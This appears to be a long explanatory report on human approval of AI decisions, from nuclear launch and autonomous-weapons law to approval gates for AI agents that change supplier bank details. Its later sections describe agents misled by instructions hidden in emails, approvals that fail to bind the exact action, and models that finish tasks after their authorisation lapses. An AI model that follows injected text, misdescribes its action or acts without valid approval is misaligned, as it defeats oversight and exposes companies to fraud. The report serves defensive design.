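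States can abandon an absolute rule. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland moved to leave the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, citing the threat from Russia. A narrow exception for border defence might have kept them in the treaty, or it might have led other states to mine their borders too.

### Arguments against them

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) warn in *The NDAA*, an Institute for Law & AI commentary on the annual US defence bill, that putting weapons policy into statute risks making it too rigid or quickly outdated. They suggest that if Congress writes detailed rules, it could have them expire after one or two years so that legislators must reconsider them.

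Expiry dates work well for detailed requirements, such as how to test a drone's software, but much less well for a ban on automated nuclear launch, which could lapse just because Congress was busy with something else. Legislators could instead require a review every two years and keep the ban in force until they vote to change it.

Another objection is that even an absolute rule can be unclear about what it covers. If the invoice agent fills in the new account number and an employee presses "save" without reading it, a company might say that a person made the change. Military terms are unclear too. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A commander who wants to use a forbidden weapon may therefore find it easier to rename it than to seek an exception.

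Drafters can reduce this problem by naming a concrete act instead of a general quality. For example, "No agent account may write to the bank-details field, and the employee must type the number obtained by phone" leaves much less room for argument than "The agent must not control bank details." Software can enforce the first half of that rule with a deny rule, and the second half stops the agent from preparing the change for someone to approve without checking. It is harder to be this concrete about what counts as a decision to go to war.

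The most serious objection to these bans is that forbidding a machine to act may allow a disaster. If twenty missiles are approaching a warship, the crew may have only seconds to respond. A sailor can't approve each interception in that time, and people would die if a rule required it. US proposals for human control of weapons therefore make exceptions for this kind of defence.

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019). They argued that faster missiles could leave a president too little time to respond, so the United States should consider an automated system with responses chosen in advance. An enemy certain of retaliation would have less reason to strike first.

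Missile defence on ships and nuclear launch differ in what happens when the machine is wrong. If a ship's defences fire at a false alarm, they usually just waste an interceptor, though they could hit a friendly aircraft. If they fail to fire at a real missile, the ship may sink. An automated nuclear system that responds to a false alarm starts the war it was meant to deter. Failing to respond at once to a real attack does much less harm, because missile submarines at sea are built to survive a first strike and can retaliate later. An absolute rule against automation is easiest to defend where a mistaken action would do far more harm than a mistaken delay. That is true of nuclear launch and, on a much smaller scale, of changing bank details, but not of missile defence.

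### Warning, advice and the decision to launch

A government can promise human control over the decision to launch nuclear weapons while using AI for much of the rest of the process. Satellites and radars first report a possible attack. Officers assess whether the report is real and advise the president, who decides whether to launch. Crews then check that the order is authentic and carry it out.

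The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 sets a policy that mainly covers the last steps of a nuclear launch. Under this policy, the use of AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards, including the checks on messages from those in command and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. A crew member must therefore act for a launch to proceed, and the absence of an objection is not enough. The policy does not list forbidden systems or set a penalty.

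On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries had made this commitment together. Their statement doesn't address the use of AI for warning or advice. It is not a treaty and includes no way to verify compliance.

The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review went further than the later statements. It committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the commitment to the warning and advice stages, although someone still has to judge which actions are critical. A posture review binds only the administration that issues it, and the later statements do not repeat this broader commitment.

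The most recent proposal is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would prohibit the use of AI in any decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon, but not in choosing nuclear targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a ban on using AI for nuclear targeting in a separate bill a few days earlier.

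| Stage | 2022 posture review | Fiscal 2025 act | 2024 US–China statement | Senate committee's fiscal 2027 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of an attack | Human involved if the step is critical | No specific rule | Not covered | Not covered |
| Assessment, advice and targeting | Human involved if the step is critical | No specific rule | Not covered | No ban on AI in targeting |
| Decision to launch | Human involved | Treated as the president's | Human control | AI prohibited |
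| Authenticating and carrying out the order | Human involved if the step is critical | AI must not weaken safeguards, and people must act | Unclear | Covered only if it involves a decision to launch or detonate |

The gap at the top of the table matters because the most famous human intervention in a nuclear false alarm happened there. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, thought that a real first strike would involve many more, and reported the warning as a false alarm. He had no authority to launch anything, so the Soviet Union could have automated his job, left every later decision to humans, and still complied with the Lima statement. Its leaders might then have learned only that an attack was under way.

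A president who has perhaps ten minutes to decide depends heavily on what the warning system reports and which options the advisers present. If AI writes the assessment and ranks the options, the president still makes the decision but has little other information to base it on. Banning AI from warning systems would go too far, since better analysis could expose false alarms. A more useful rule would require a person to assess the sensor data independently before anyone reports an attack to the president.

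### Directive 3000.09 and human judgment

For conventional weapons, US policy is much more permissive. Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's rule on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive does not ban these weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

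That phrase does not mean that a person must approve each strike, though many people read it that way. Basumallik and colleagues cite Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the directive requires human involvement in the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control. A person can assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself.

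Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to patrol a ten-kilometre stretch of desert for two hours and attack tanks. The commander knows that the enemy has an armoured column there and that the nearest village is far away. The drone finds and destroys four tanks, and nobody approves the individual attacks. Under the directive, this can count as appropriate human judgment because a person chose the place, the time and the type of target.

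The arrangement depends on the situation staying as the commander expected. If a convoy of refugees drives into the area after an hour, the commander's earlier judgment no longer covers what the drone might do. To deal with this, the directive requires weapons to finish their attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or get more input from an operator. That works for limits the drone can measure, such as elapsed time or a boundary line, but less well if the drone has to detect that different people are now in front of it.

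The Pentagon's main approval step is a senior review of each new type of autonomous weapon, long before any attack. According to Basumallik and colleagues, three officials must approve a system before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The system needs approval again before the military can use it in operations, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the research official. The reviewers consider matters such as testing, legality and whether operators can understand the weapon and switch it off.

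Any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the review for an "urgent military need". The directive also exempts some systems, including missile defences that a person supervises. Both exceptions seem reasonable, but urgent need is common in war, and a waiver granted for one emergency can easily outlast it.

The review lets senior people with time and expertise examine a weapon before anyone is under fire. But they approve a type of weapon for expected conditions, while harm depends on how a unit uses it on a particular day. Because "appropriate" has no fixed meaning, the same directive can cover a ship's guns and a drone over a city, but it is also hard to show that a commander used too little judgment.

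In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The 2023 requirements may therefore change, and the Pentagon can change them without a vote in Congress because they are department policy, not statute.

### The Senate's fiscal 2027 proposals

Partly for that reason, several members of Congress tried in 2026 to require human control of weapons by law, after a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over contract terms. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. Its AI provisions largely follow the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced two days earlier. According to the Arms Control Association, they also include substantial parts of Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility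 in Defense Systems Act of 2026*.

The Coons–Reed bill lists three entries under a heading for prohibitions, but they work in different ways. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) makes them sound like sweeping bans.

The ban on using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon is a full prohibition. The second entry forbids using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without a warrant based on probable cause. A judge can therefore approve the surveillance, as a court can approve live facial recognition in Europe. The entry also exempts activities that comply with "applicable provisions of law", which could be a broad exemption. The third entry forbids lethal force by autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". This restates the directive's standard as a prohibition,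 so the drone over the desert would probably still be legal, and it is misleading to call the entry a ban on killer robots.

The bill's definitions of the levels of human judgment describe levels of risk instead. A weapon is at Level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to human life, and at Level 2 if the risk is moderate or high. Neither definition includes what a person must do, so an officer using a Level 2 weapon can't tell from its level whether to approve each target, watch a screen, or set a boundary and leave.

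The committee's text would require systems to allow supervision, let operators intervene or end an attack, include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and record the data and logic behind target selection. The Arms Control Association notes that the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy. The senators evidently wanted more autonomous weapons, with better controls.

The Coons–Reed bill has ten exceptions to its oversight and review requirements. They include non-lethal cyber tools, mines, and supervised weapons that stop urgent or massed attacks by firing at equipment, such as incoming missiles, not people. The exception for mines is notable because a mine attacks whatever sets it off, without human involvement, and cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. The exceptions do not apply to the three prohibitions, so the nuclear ban has no emergency clause, though another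 statute could override it.

The last exception covers a weapon that no operator monitors continuously, if the defence secretary has reviewed it and found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The secretary must tell the congressional defence committees, and any one of them can object within 30 days. The sponsors thus accepted that human supervision may sometimes make a weapon more dangerous. This is sensible if the purpose of supervision is to prevent mistakes, but it would not satisfy Sparrow. The exception also relies on the secretary to compare the systems fairly, and on busy committees to notice a problem within a month.

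In July, members of the House proposed the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. It would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Because of the word "or", an operator who only watches could satisfy this requirement. A second requirement, which would last five years, is stricter. Commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI. Missile defence would be exempt.

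The main House defence bill left more to the Pentagon. The House Armed Services Committee included a section that would give the department a year to update its policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems. The new policy would need procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force.

The Senate committee approved its whole bill by 18 votes to 9, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026). Kelly and Gillibrand were among the nine Democrats who voted against it, although the text included Kelly's ideas. A vote on a $1.15 trillion defence bill is weak evidence of anyone's view of its AI provisions.

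The House passed its version on 22 July, and on 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated between the chambers. The committee's announcement does not mention AI. The negotiated text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, was still a bill, and negotiators often drop or rewrite provisions at this stage. The June wording is therefore good evidence of what the Senate committee wanted, but not of what US law says.

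### The Geneva talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2023 they told a group of experts to work out elements of an agreement, which might or might not be binding, and to report to a review conference in 2026. On 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026).

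They again left open whether the rules will be legally binding. The Science Diplomat also reported that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and that Russia has resisted binding rules. Because the convention's members decide by consensus, either country could block a treaty there.

Supporters of a treaty argue that governments can ignore a political declaration whenever it becomes inconvenient, while a treaty obliges members to change their laws and military orders. Those who prefer a declaration can answer that a treaty without the largest military powers would bind mostly the countries least likely to build these weapons. Both are partly right. The mine ban treaty reduced the use and production of mines even though the United States, Russia and China never joined, but the recent withdrawals show that members may leave when they feel threatened.

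The content of the rules may matter as much as their legal force. A binding treaty that required only "appropriate" judgment could change less than a nonbinding text with concrete limits on targets and areas. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects people can't predict, and those that target human beings, while limiting the rest by target, place, duration and supervision. The bans would create prohibited practices, because no commander could approve such a weapon. The limits would work more like Directive 3000.09.

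### How an outsider could tell whether a person decided

All of these rules are hard to check from outside. A drone that waits for an operator's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other overnight. Inspectors therefore can't check compliance by counting weapons, as they can with limits on missiles.

Verifying that a machine lacks a power is easier than verifying that a person used judgment. An auditor can check the invoice agent's permissions, then ask it in a test to change a bank account and see whether the attempt fails. For nuclear weapons, an inspector could in principle confirm that a launch requires physical acts by two people and that no computer can perform them. But no nuclear power would let a rival examine its launch systems so closely, so the Lima statement depends on trust and on each side's own interest in avoiding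 an accident.

A record that a person approved a machine's proposal does little to prove that the person checked it. An investigator would also want to know what the person saw, when the proposal arrived, how long the person took and whether they could refuse without being punished. If one officer approved 200 targets in an hour, each got 18 seconds on average, which is too short for a careful check. A long delay is weaker evidence, since the officer may have been doing something else. If the officer never refused a proposal, the machine could be excellent or the officer could be approving everything.

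Independent evidence is more persuasive. Under the House proposal for non-AI verification, investigators could look for a scout's report or a surveillance photograph that someone examined before the strike. Finding neither would suggest that the check never happened. The target-selection records in the Senate committee's draft would show why the machine chose a target, which investigators could compare with what the operator knew. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses. But the Pentagon's testing office, which would have to confirm that the weapons work as expected, faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

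Congress already receives some information about the senior review. The fiscal 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. It must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. Until the end of 2029, a separate law also requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the notification rule doesn't require an update when a waiver runs past its expected end, and propose adding that requirement. Even then, legislators would learn which weapons skipped the review but would not learn whether anyone exercised judgment in a given attack.

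In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution for rival countries. Each military would keep a detailed record of every engagement, including the human operator's part in it, and compute from it a cryptographic hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint. The military could share the code without revealing the record. If investigators later had reason to examine an attack, the military would give them the record, and they would compute the code again. If the record had been altered since the attack, the codes would not match.

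This would make it hard to alter the record after a scandal, but a military could still enter false information from the start, leave out an attack or refuse to hand anything over. Investigators could catch some omissions by comparing the codes with satellite images and witness accounts of strikes. They would still have difficulty with an accurate record of an operator who looked at the screen and gave approval with very little understanding.

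## What happens when an action needs approval

The company in the opening example doesn't let its agent change suppliers' bank details. A less strict company might let the agent prepare the change, which the software would make once a person approves. On Monday, this second company gets an email from Alder Paper, an invented supplier, asking it to send future payments to a new account. The agent finds Alder's record and issues a tool call to replace the old account number.

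The harness holds the call, so the old account number stays in place. Purchasing systems already do the same with changes that people enter. The Bank of England's supplier guide, *Entering Bank Account Details*, describes a portal that gives each change a request number and applies the change only after a Bank employee approves it.

The software then sends an approval request to a finance manager, who phones Alder on a number the company has used before. Alder confirms the change, and the manager approves it. Just before acting, the software checks that the action is still the one the manager approved, that the approval is still valid, and that nobody has edited Alder's record in the meantime. It makes the change once, marks the approval as used and saves a record.

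A company can also put the hold at a later step. In accounts software from Ungerboeck, a company can require a second user to approve a supplier's new bank details before anyone pays that supplier. This works as long as nobody can pay the supplier through another system.

### What the request must show

| Item | In the request about Alder Paper |
|---|---|
| Exact action | Replace the bank account number on Alder's supplier record |
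| Target | Old account ending 4417, new account ending 9082 |
| Amount | Nothing now, but an $80,000 invoice is due on Friday |
| Effect | All future payments go to the new account |
| Way of undoing it | An employee can restore the old number, but the company may not recover payments already sent |
| Evidence | Monday's email, from Alder's usual address. Nobody has phoned Alder yet. Alder's phone number on file last changed two years ago |

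A form that showed only the money leaving the account would show zero for this change. The form includes a line about undoing the change because the payments that follow may be hard to recover. The Washington State Auditor's Office's *Best Practices for ACH Electronic Payments* (2022) warns that payments through ACH, the main US network for bank-to-bank transfers, are final once executed. The receiving bank doesn't have to honour a request to return the money, and fraudsters usually move it quickly.

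IMDA recommends short, clear requests that make the risk plain, instead of long logs. The software should fill in the action, target and amount from the tool call being held for approval. The agent can explain what it is doing in a sentence, but if it has misread the email or is following instructions hidden in it, it may convincingly describe the wrong action.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, tested how much this matters, using 15 language models as reviewers. The models caught 30% of attacks when they read the agent's description, and 98% when they read a request built from the actual call. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, built a similar request into a web browser that an agent operates. Across 24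 scenarios, attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time without this request, depending on the model, and never succeeded with it. The results show that an agent's description can hide what a reviewer needs, but neither experiment used human reviewers, so they don't show how many people would notice that information in a better request.

The agent's explanation can still help if the request labels it as the agent's and shows it beside the real action. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy explains complex commands and their side effects in plain language, because few people can read a long command at a glance. IMDA also suggests showing a confidence score, but the score adds little if it comes from the same model that misread the email.

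### Evidence that doesn't come from the person asking

A request can contain plenty of evidence that all comes from one source. In January 2021 a fraudster asked the city of Baltimore to change a supplier's account and sent a letter and a voided cheque in the supplier's name. Someone claiming to be the supplier's chief financial officer also phoned the finance department. Two days later the city sent $376,213, CBS News reported. Neither the letter, the cheque nor the call came from the supplier, although they seemed to support one another.

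Such evidence is getting easier to fake. In 2025–26, the UK's national fraud reporting agency recorded a 370% increase in fraud reports that identified AI as an enabler, according to RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*. Some of that rise may be due to victims being more aware of AI.

The UW System (2019), which runs Wisconsin's public universities, lists what its staff may count as independent confirmation. They can use contact details already in the financial system or on an earlier invoice that the university paid successfully, but they can't call the number on the new invoice or reply to the email that asked for the change. They can also use a web search showing that the company's address matches, though this is much weaker because a fraudster can copy a real address.

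Even the number on file can be wrong. The Washington State Auditor's Office's *How to prevent ACH and bank fraud* (2020) describes hackers who took over a supplier's email account and asked a government agency to update the supplier's contact details. The agency emailed the known address to check, and the hackers confirmed the update. When they later asked to change the bank account, the agency followed its procedure by calling the number in its system, and reached the hackers.

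Purchasing software can allow this. Oracle's *Internal Supplier Profile Bank Account Change* describes a system that sends bank changes for approval but immediately applies changes that don't need it. If a company doesn't require approval for new phone numbers, the protection for bank accounts depends on a number that can be changed without approval. The Auditor's Office recommends requiring a second check of emailed contact changes and keeping a log of them. If a bank change follows soon after a contact change, staff should confirm it in several other ways. This is why the request about Alder shows when its phone number last changed.

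Banks can also supply independent evidence. Once the EU's new Payment Services Regulation applies, payment firms will have to check that a payee's name matches the account number for transfers that existing rules on instant payments don't cover, according to Morrison Foerster's *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation*.

### Tying the approval to the exact action

After the manager approves the account ending 9082, the agent might read another email and change the pending call to an account ending 5530. If the manager's approval was for "update Alder Paper", it would cover either number. To prevent this, the software can compute a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the complete call when it builds the approval request, compute it again just before running the call, and refuse to run the call if the hashes differ.

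European payment law already has a rule of this kind, called dynamic linking. Under *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, the payer must be able to see the amount and the payee. The code that authorises the payment must be specific to both, so someone who steals the code for a $500 payment can't use it to send $5,000 elsewhere.

Many AI agents have lacked an equivalent. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories about since-fixed faults in three agent products. In 12, the approval didn't cover what the agent did. In the other five, the approval remained valid after a change that should have cancelled it, such as someone rewriting an approved script. Kodathala and colleagues studied ten systems for running agents and were able to test eight for whether an action could change after approval. In four of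 those eight, it could. These findings show that the problem occurs in real products, but not how often it causes harm.

An approved action can also stay the same while something it depends on changes. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) describes this problem in software releases, where an approved file stays the same but other files it refers to change. The same problem can occur with payments. If a manager approves "$80,000 to Alder Paper" on Tuesday and someone changes Alder's account on Wednesday, Friday's payment still matches the approved payee and amount, but the money goes to a different bank account. The approval should therefore include the account number as well as the supplier's name.

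Checking each condition separately can cause a subtler failure, in which every check passes but no single approval meets all the conditions. For example, one manager approves a change to version 7 of Alder's record. Someone then edits the record, creating version 8. A second manager approves a change to version 8 but later withdraws the approval. A check for any approval still in force finds the first manager's, and a check for any approval of a change to the current version finds the second manager's. Both checks pass, although the only approval still in force is for version 7. Santos-Grueiro proposes requiring a single approval that meets every condition at the moment the action takes effect.

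It isn't safe to rely on the agent to notice that an approval has lapsed. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks in which an approval, or a fact behind it, changed partway through. The instructions stated the authorisation rule, but without a notice of the change, all five models usually finished the task anyway, even when they could have checked for changes. Timely notices prevented nearly all of these unauthorised actions for three models and fewer for the other two.

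### How long an approval lasts

An approval for one change should work only once. Otherwise the agent could reuse it months later to restore an account that Alder has since closed.

An approval also needs an expiry time, because a decision can become wrong while it waits. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) measured this in five simulated computer systems that adjust themselves, including a sensor network and a system for assigning jobs to servers. Between 3.4% and 24.7% of approvals that were correct at first were wrong eight steps later, even with no attacker involved. A step means something different in each simulation, so the figures don't suggest a particular expiry time in minutes or hours.

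Their solution is to estimate how long each approval will stay valid from how close the system is to a limit and how quickly it has been moving:

estimated life = distance from the limit ÷ recent change per step

In an accounts department, a manager might approve a payment because it leaves the company $60,000 above its minimum cash balance. If the balance has lately moved by about $20,000 a day, the approval is good for about three days. If the payment leaves only $10,000 to spare, the approval is good for half a day. In the simulations, this method cut the share of outdated approvals to between 0% and 1.8%. One large unexpected bill could still use up the margin in an afternoon and make the approval outdated.

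The formula doesn't suit Alder's bank details, which don't drift towards a limit. A single event, such as Alder calling to say that it never sent the email, makes that approval wrong. A fixed expiry time and a fresh check before the change takes effect make more sense. The approval must also outlast any waiting period. Baltimore now makes account changes wait 48 hours, so an approval that expired after 24 hours would lapse before the change could take effect.

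### Forms of approval

A reviewer can have more options than yes and no. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six others: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. The form of approval affects how much work the reviewer does and which mistakes can get through.

| Form | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Little time, but a nearly correct action has to start again | A reviewer who clicks without reading |
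| Editing | More time, and a new check of the edited version | Mistakes the reviewer adds, or a sound draft of something the company shouldn't do |
| Written justification | Several minutes per request | Stock phrases that reviewers paste in |
| Two approvers | Twice the staff time and often a longer delay | Anything that deceives both |
| A whole plan | Longer reading at the start | Steps that the agent changes later |
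| A class of actions for a limited time | One careful decision about the limits | A harmful action that fits within them |

Editing a proposed action creates a new action, which needs its own approval. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) illustrate this in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* with an agent that drafts an email announcing an event. Instead of approving the draft, the reviewer tells the agent to change the date to 31 October, and the agent writes a new email. If the software treated the reviewer's reply as approval, it would send text that nobody had read, and the agent might have dropped the address while correcting the date.

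IMDA suggests asking reviewers for a written justification for high-risk actions. If the question is "Why did you approve this?", a reviewer can simply write "Looks fine." A better question is "Whom did you speak to at Alder, and on what number?", because the reviewer can't answer it honestly without having made the call.

Two-person approval is the usual safeguard for bank changes, but its value depends on how many of the first reviewer's misses the second reviewer catches. If 5% of requests are fraudulent, each fraud costs $50,000 and the first reviewer catches 90%, the earlier formula gives $225 of additional expected loss prevented per request by a second reviewer who catches 90% of the rest. A second reviewer who trusts the first and catches only 10% of the rest prevents $25. For an ordinary $20,000 payment with a one in a thousand chance of error, even the better second reviewer prevents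 only $1.80 of expected loss, less than the $5 cost of a review.

Several approvers can all miss the same fraud, as happened in Baltimore. In December 2024 a fraudster posed as an employee of a city supplier, and a city employee approved the fake contact without checking with the supplier. Two other employees later approved changes to the bank account, supported by fake voided cheques. The city sent $1.52 million and recovered about $721,000, according to CBS News' *Baltimore lost $800,000 in vendor payment fraud scheme, inspector general finds*. Officials told The Baltimore Banner that the employees had broken no city policy. The receiving bank raised the alarm because the account holder's name didn't match the supplier's.

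A third approver looking at the same cheque would probably not have helped. It is better to give the two approvers different work. For example, one could phone the supplier while the other checks who owns the new account. They shouldn't both rely on the same phone number or document supplied by the requester.

Approving a whole plan or batch saves time but makes details easier to miss. For a batch of payments, European law ties the approval to the total amount and the specified payees. According to questions submitted to the European Banking Authority, one file might contain thousands of account numbers, and making the payer aware of every payee is impractical. Checking the total would reveal an extra $80,000 but not an $80,000 payment sent to the wrong account. A reviewer's time is better spent checking a list of what has changed since the last batch, such as new suppliers and new account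 numbers.

CodeBuddy lets users approve a class of actions at once. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. If a later command fits an approved pattern but looks riskier, the software can prompt the user again. Lasting permission spares an engineer from repeatedly approving the same harmless command, but permanent permission can easily outlast the reason for it.

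Kodathala and colleagues set stricter conditions for such permissions. Every detail must match what the person approved, except those the person deliberately left open within a limit, and the permission must have an expiry date and a maximum number of uses. For example, a manager could approve up to ten payments of at most $500 each to Alder's current account before the end of January. This form doesn't suit changes to bank details, because someone needs to check the new account number each time.

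### When nobody answers

If the manager is away, the software can refuse the change, hold it, or let it go ahead. IMDA recommends refusing by default when reviewers are unreachable or the agent tries something that no approval policy covers.

Refusing is safe when doing nothing causes little harm. While Alder's change is unapproved, the company can still pay Friday's invoice to the old account. If Alder really has closed that account, the payment will probably come back, which is a much smaller problem than sending $80,000 to a thief. A refusal must also cover other ways of reaching the same result, such as creating a second supplier called "Alder Paper Ltd" with the new account number.

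Holding the action saves the agent and supplier from starting again, and is safe if a delay does no harm and the software rechecks everything before running it. But held actions pile up, and a manager who returns from a week's holiday to 90 of them may clear them carelessly. Giving every hold an expiry time partly solves this, since old requests become refusals. The software should also merge duplicates and limit how many requests an agent can have open. Kodathala and colleagues found no such limit within a single run in any of the seven systems where they could test for one.

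Going ahead without an answer is safe mainly for protective steps that someone can easily undo, such as pausing payments overnight. Some companies also use silence as part of a check on changes to suppliers' bank details. One company told NeuGroup, a network for corporate finance staff, that it uses "negative confirmation", emailing the supplier's existing contacts about the change so they can object if they didn't request it. This works well as an extra check during a waiting period, but silence alone is poor evidence that the change is genuine, because the supplier's accounts clerk may be on leave or a hacker may be reading the mailbox.

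### Who may approve

A reviewer has to know what a bad request looks like. The Washington State Auditor's Office tells staff to be wary of a change to bank details just before a large payment, and Alder's email arrived four days before an $80,000 invoice was due. A software engineer who could spot a dangerous command might see nothing odd about that timing. IMDA likewise notes that people who have an agent write code for them may be unable to judge whether the code is sound.

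The reviewer also needs the authority to make the change themselves, and to refuse it without asking anyone's permission. Otherwise the request should go to someone more senior. Enough time is just as important and easier to overlook. If checking a bank change takes 15 minutes, checking 20 takes five hours, and a manager with one free hour will skip most of the phone calls.

Independence means that nobody who benefits from an action should approve it. Ungerboeck's software enforces part of this by preventing users from approving their own changes, whatever their access rights. The Auditor's Office also recommends the usual practice of having different people pay suppliers and edit their records. In Cheng and colleagues' example, by contrast, the person who started the task approves the email. That is reasonable for an event announcement, but for bank details it would let a dishonest employee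 approve their own fraudulent change. A buyer who urgently needs Alder's next delivery would also be a poor choice of approver, even if honest.

The agent must also be unable to write or change the reviewer's answer. If the reviewer approves by typing "yes" in a chat that the agent can write to, a compromised agent could type the "yes" itself. Banks have long used a separate channel for large transfers. *Best Practices for Sending Wire Transfers* (2023), from the Washington State Auditor's Office, recommends a callback service, in which the bank contacts a designated official, who gives a passcode before the bank releases the money. A separate device isn't always necessary, though. In Kodathala and colleagues' experiments, approving on a phone had no measurable advantage over using a trusted confirmation screen on the agent's own computer, but that result wouldn't hold if an attacker took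 over the whole computer.

### The approval record

The approval record should let someone who wasn't there reconstruct the decision. For Alder, it should include the exact tool call, the request as the manager saw it, the evidence, the manager's name and answer, the times, and the result of the final check. It should store copies, not just links, because Alder's own record will look different after the change. It should also include refused and expired requests, since three refused attempts to change the same account are a strong reason to suspect a fourth.

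A log that the agent or its operator can edit is weak evidence in a later dispute over who approved what. Kodathala and colleagues found that none of the ten systems they studied produced an approval record that an outsider could verify. In their own design, the reviewer's phone signs the hash of the action with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The signature proves that the manager's phone approved the change to account 9082 but not that the manager called Alder first, so the record also needs a note of the call, which an investigator can compare with the phone company's logs.

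## How often human reviewers catch harmful actions

A clear approval request gives no protection if the reviewer still approves a harmful action. The threshold examples used invented figures, in which the attentive clerk caught 90% of wrong payments and the careless one caught 15%. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a measured catch rate for people supervising a coding agent, which was slightly below the careless clerk's 15%.

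### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic makes Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a study in which a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in coding sessions where the agent's commands needed their approval. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen was different, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about approvals.

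They stopped the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer, an AI classifier that decides whether an action may run, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them stopped, and the other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Automated reviewer stopped it | Automated reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
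| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a person and the automated check had both reviewed every one of these commands, and either could have stopped a command, they would have caught 943, only six more than the 937 the automated check caught alone.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, though some of it may arise because people who click through requests quickly reach their fiftieth sooner. Fatigue within a session explains only a small part of the missed commands, since testers missed about 83% even near the start.

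The study's main limitation is that the testers weren't working on their own projects. They had nothing to lose by approving the deletion of a stranger's test files, so they had less reason to read the command than a developer with a year's work on the same computer. Knowing that it was a test might have made them more careful or convinced them that nothing could go wrong.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the 13.6% catch rate is an average across people. The study can't show whether a small group of careful people catches nearly everything or everybody misses about six in seven. In the first case, a company can find the careful people and give them the job, but in the second it has to change the job.

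The comparison also leaves out false alarms. A reviewer who refused every command would have scored 100% and made the agent useless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the company's automated reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in employees' sessions, but there is no matching figure for the 1,053 testers.

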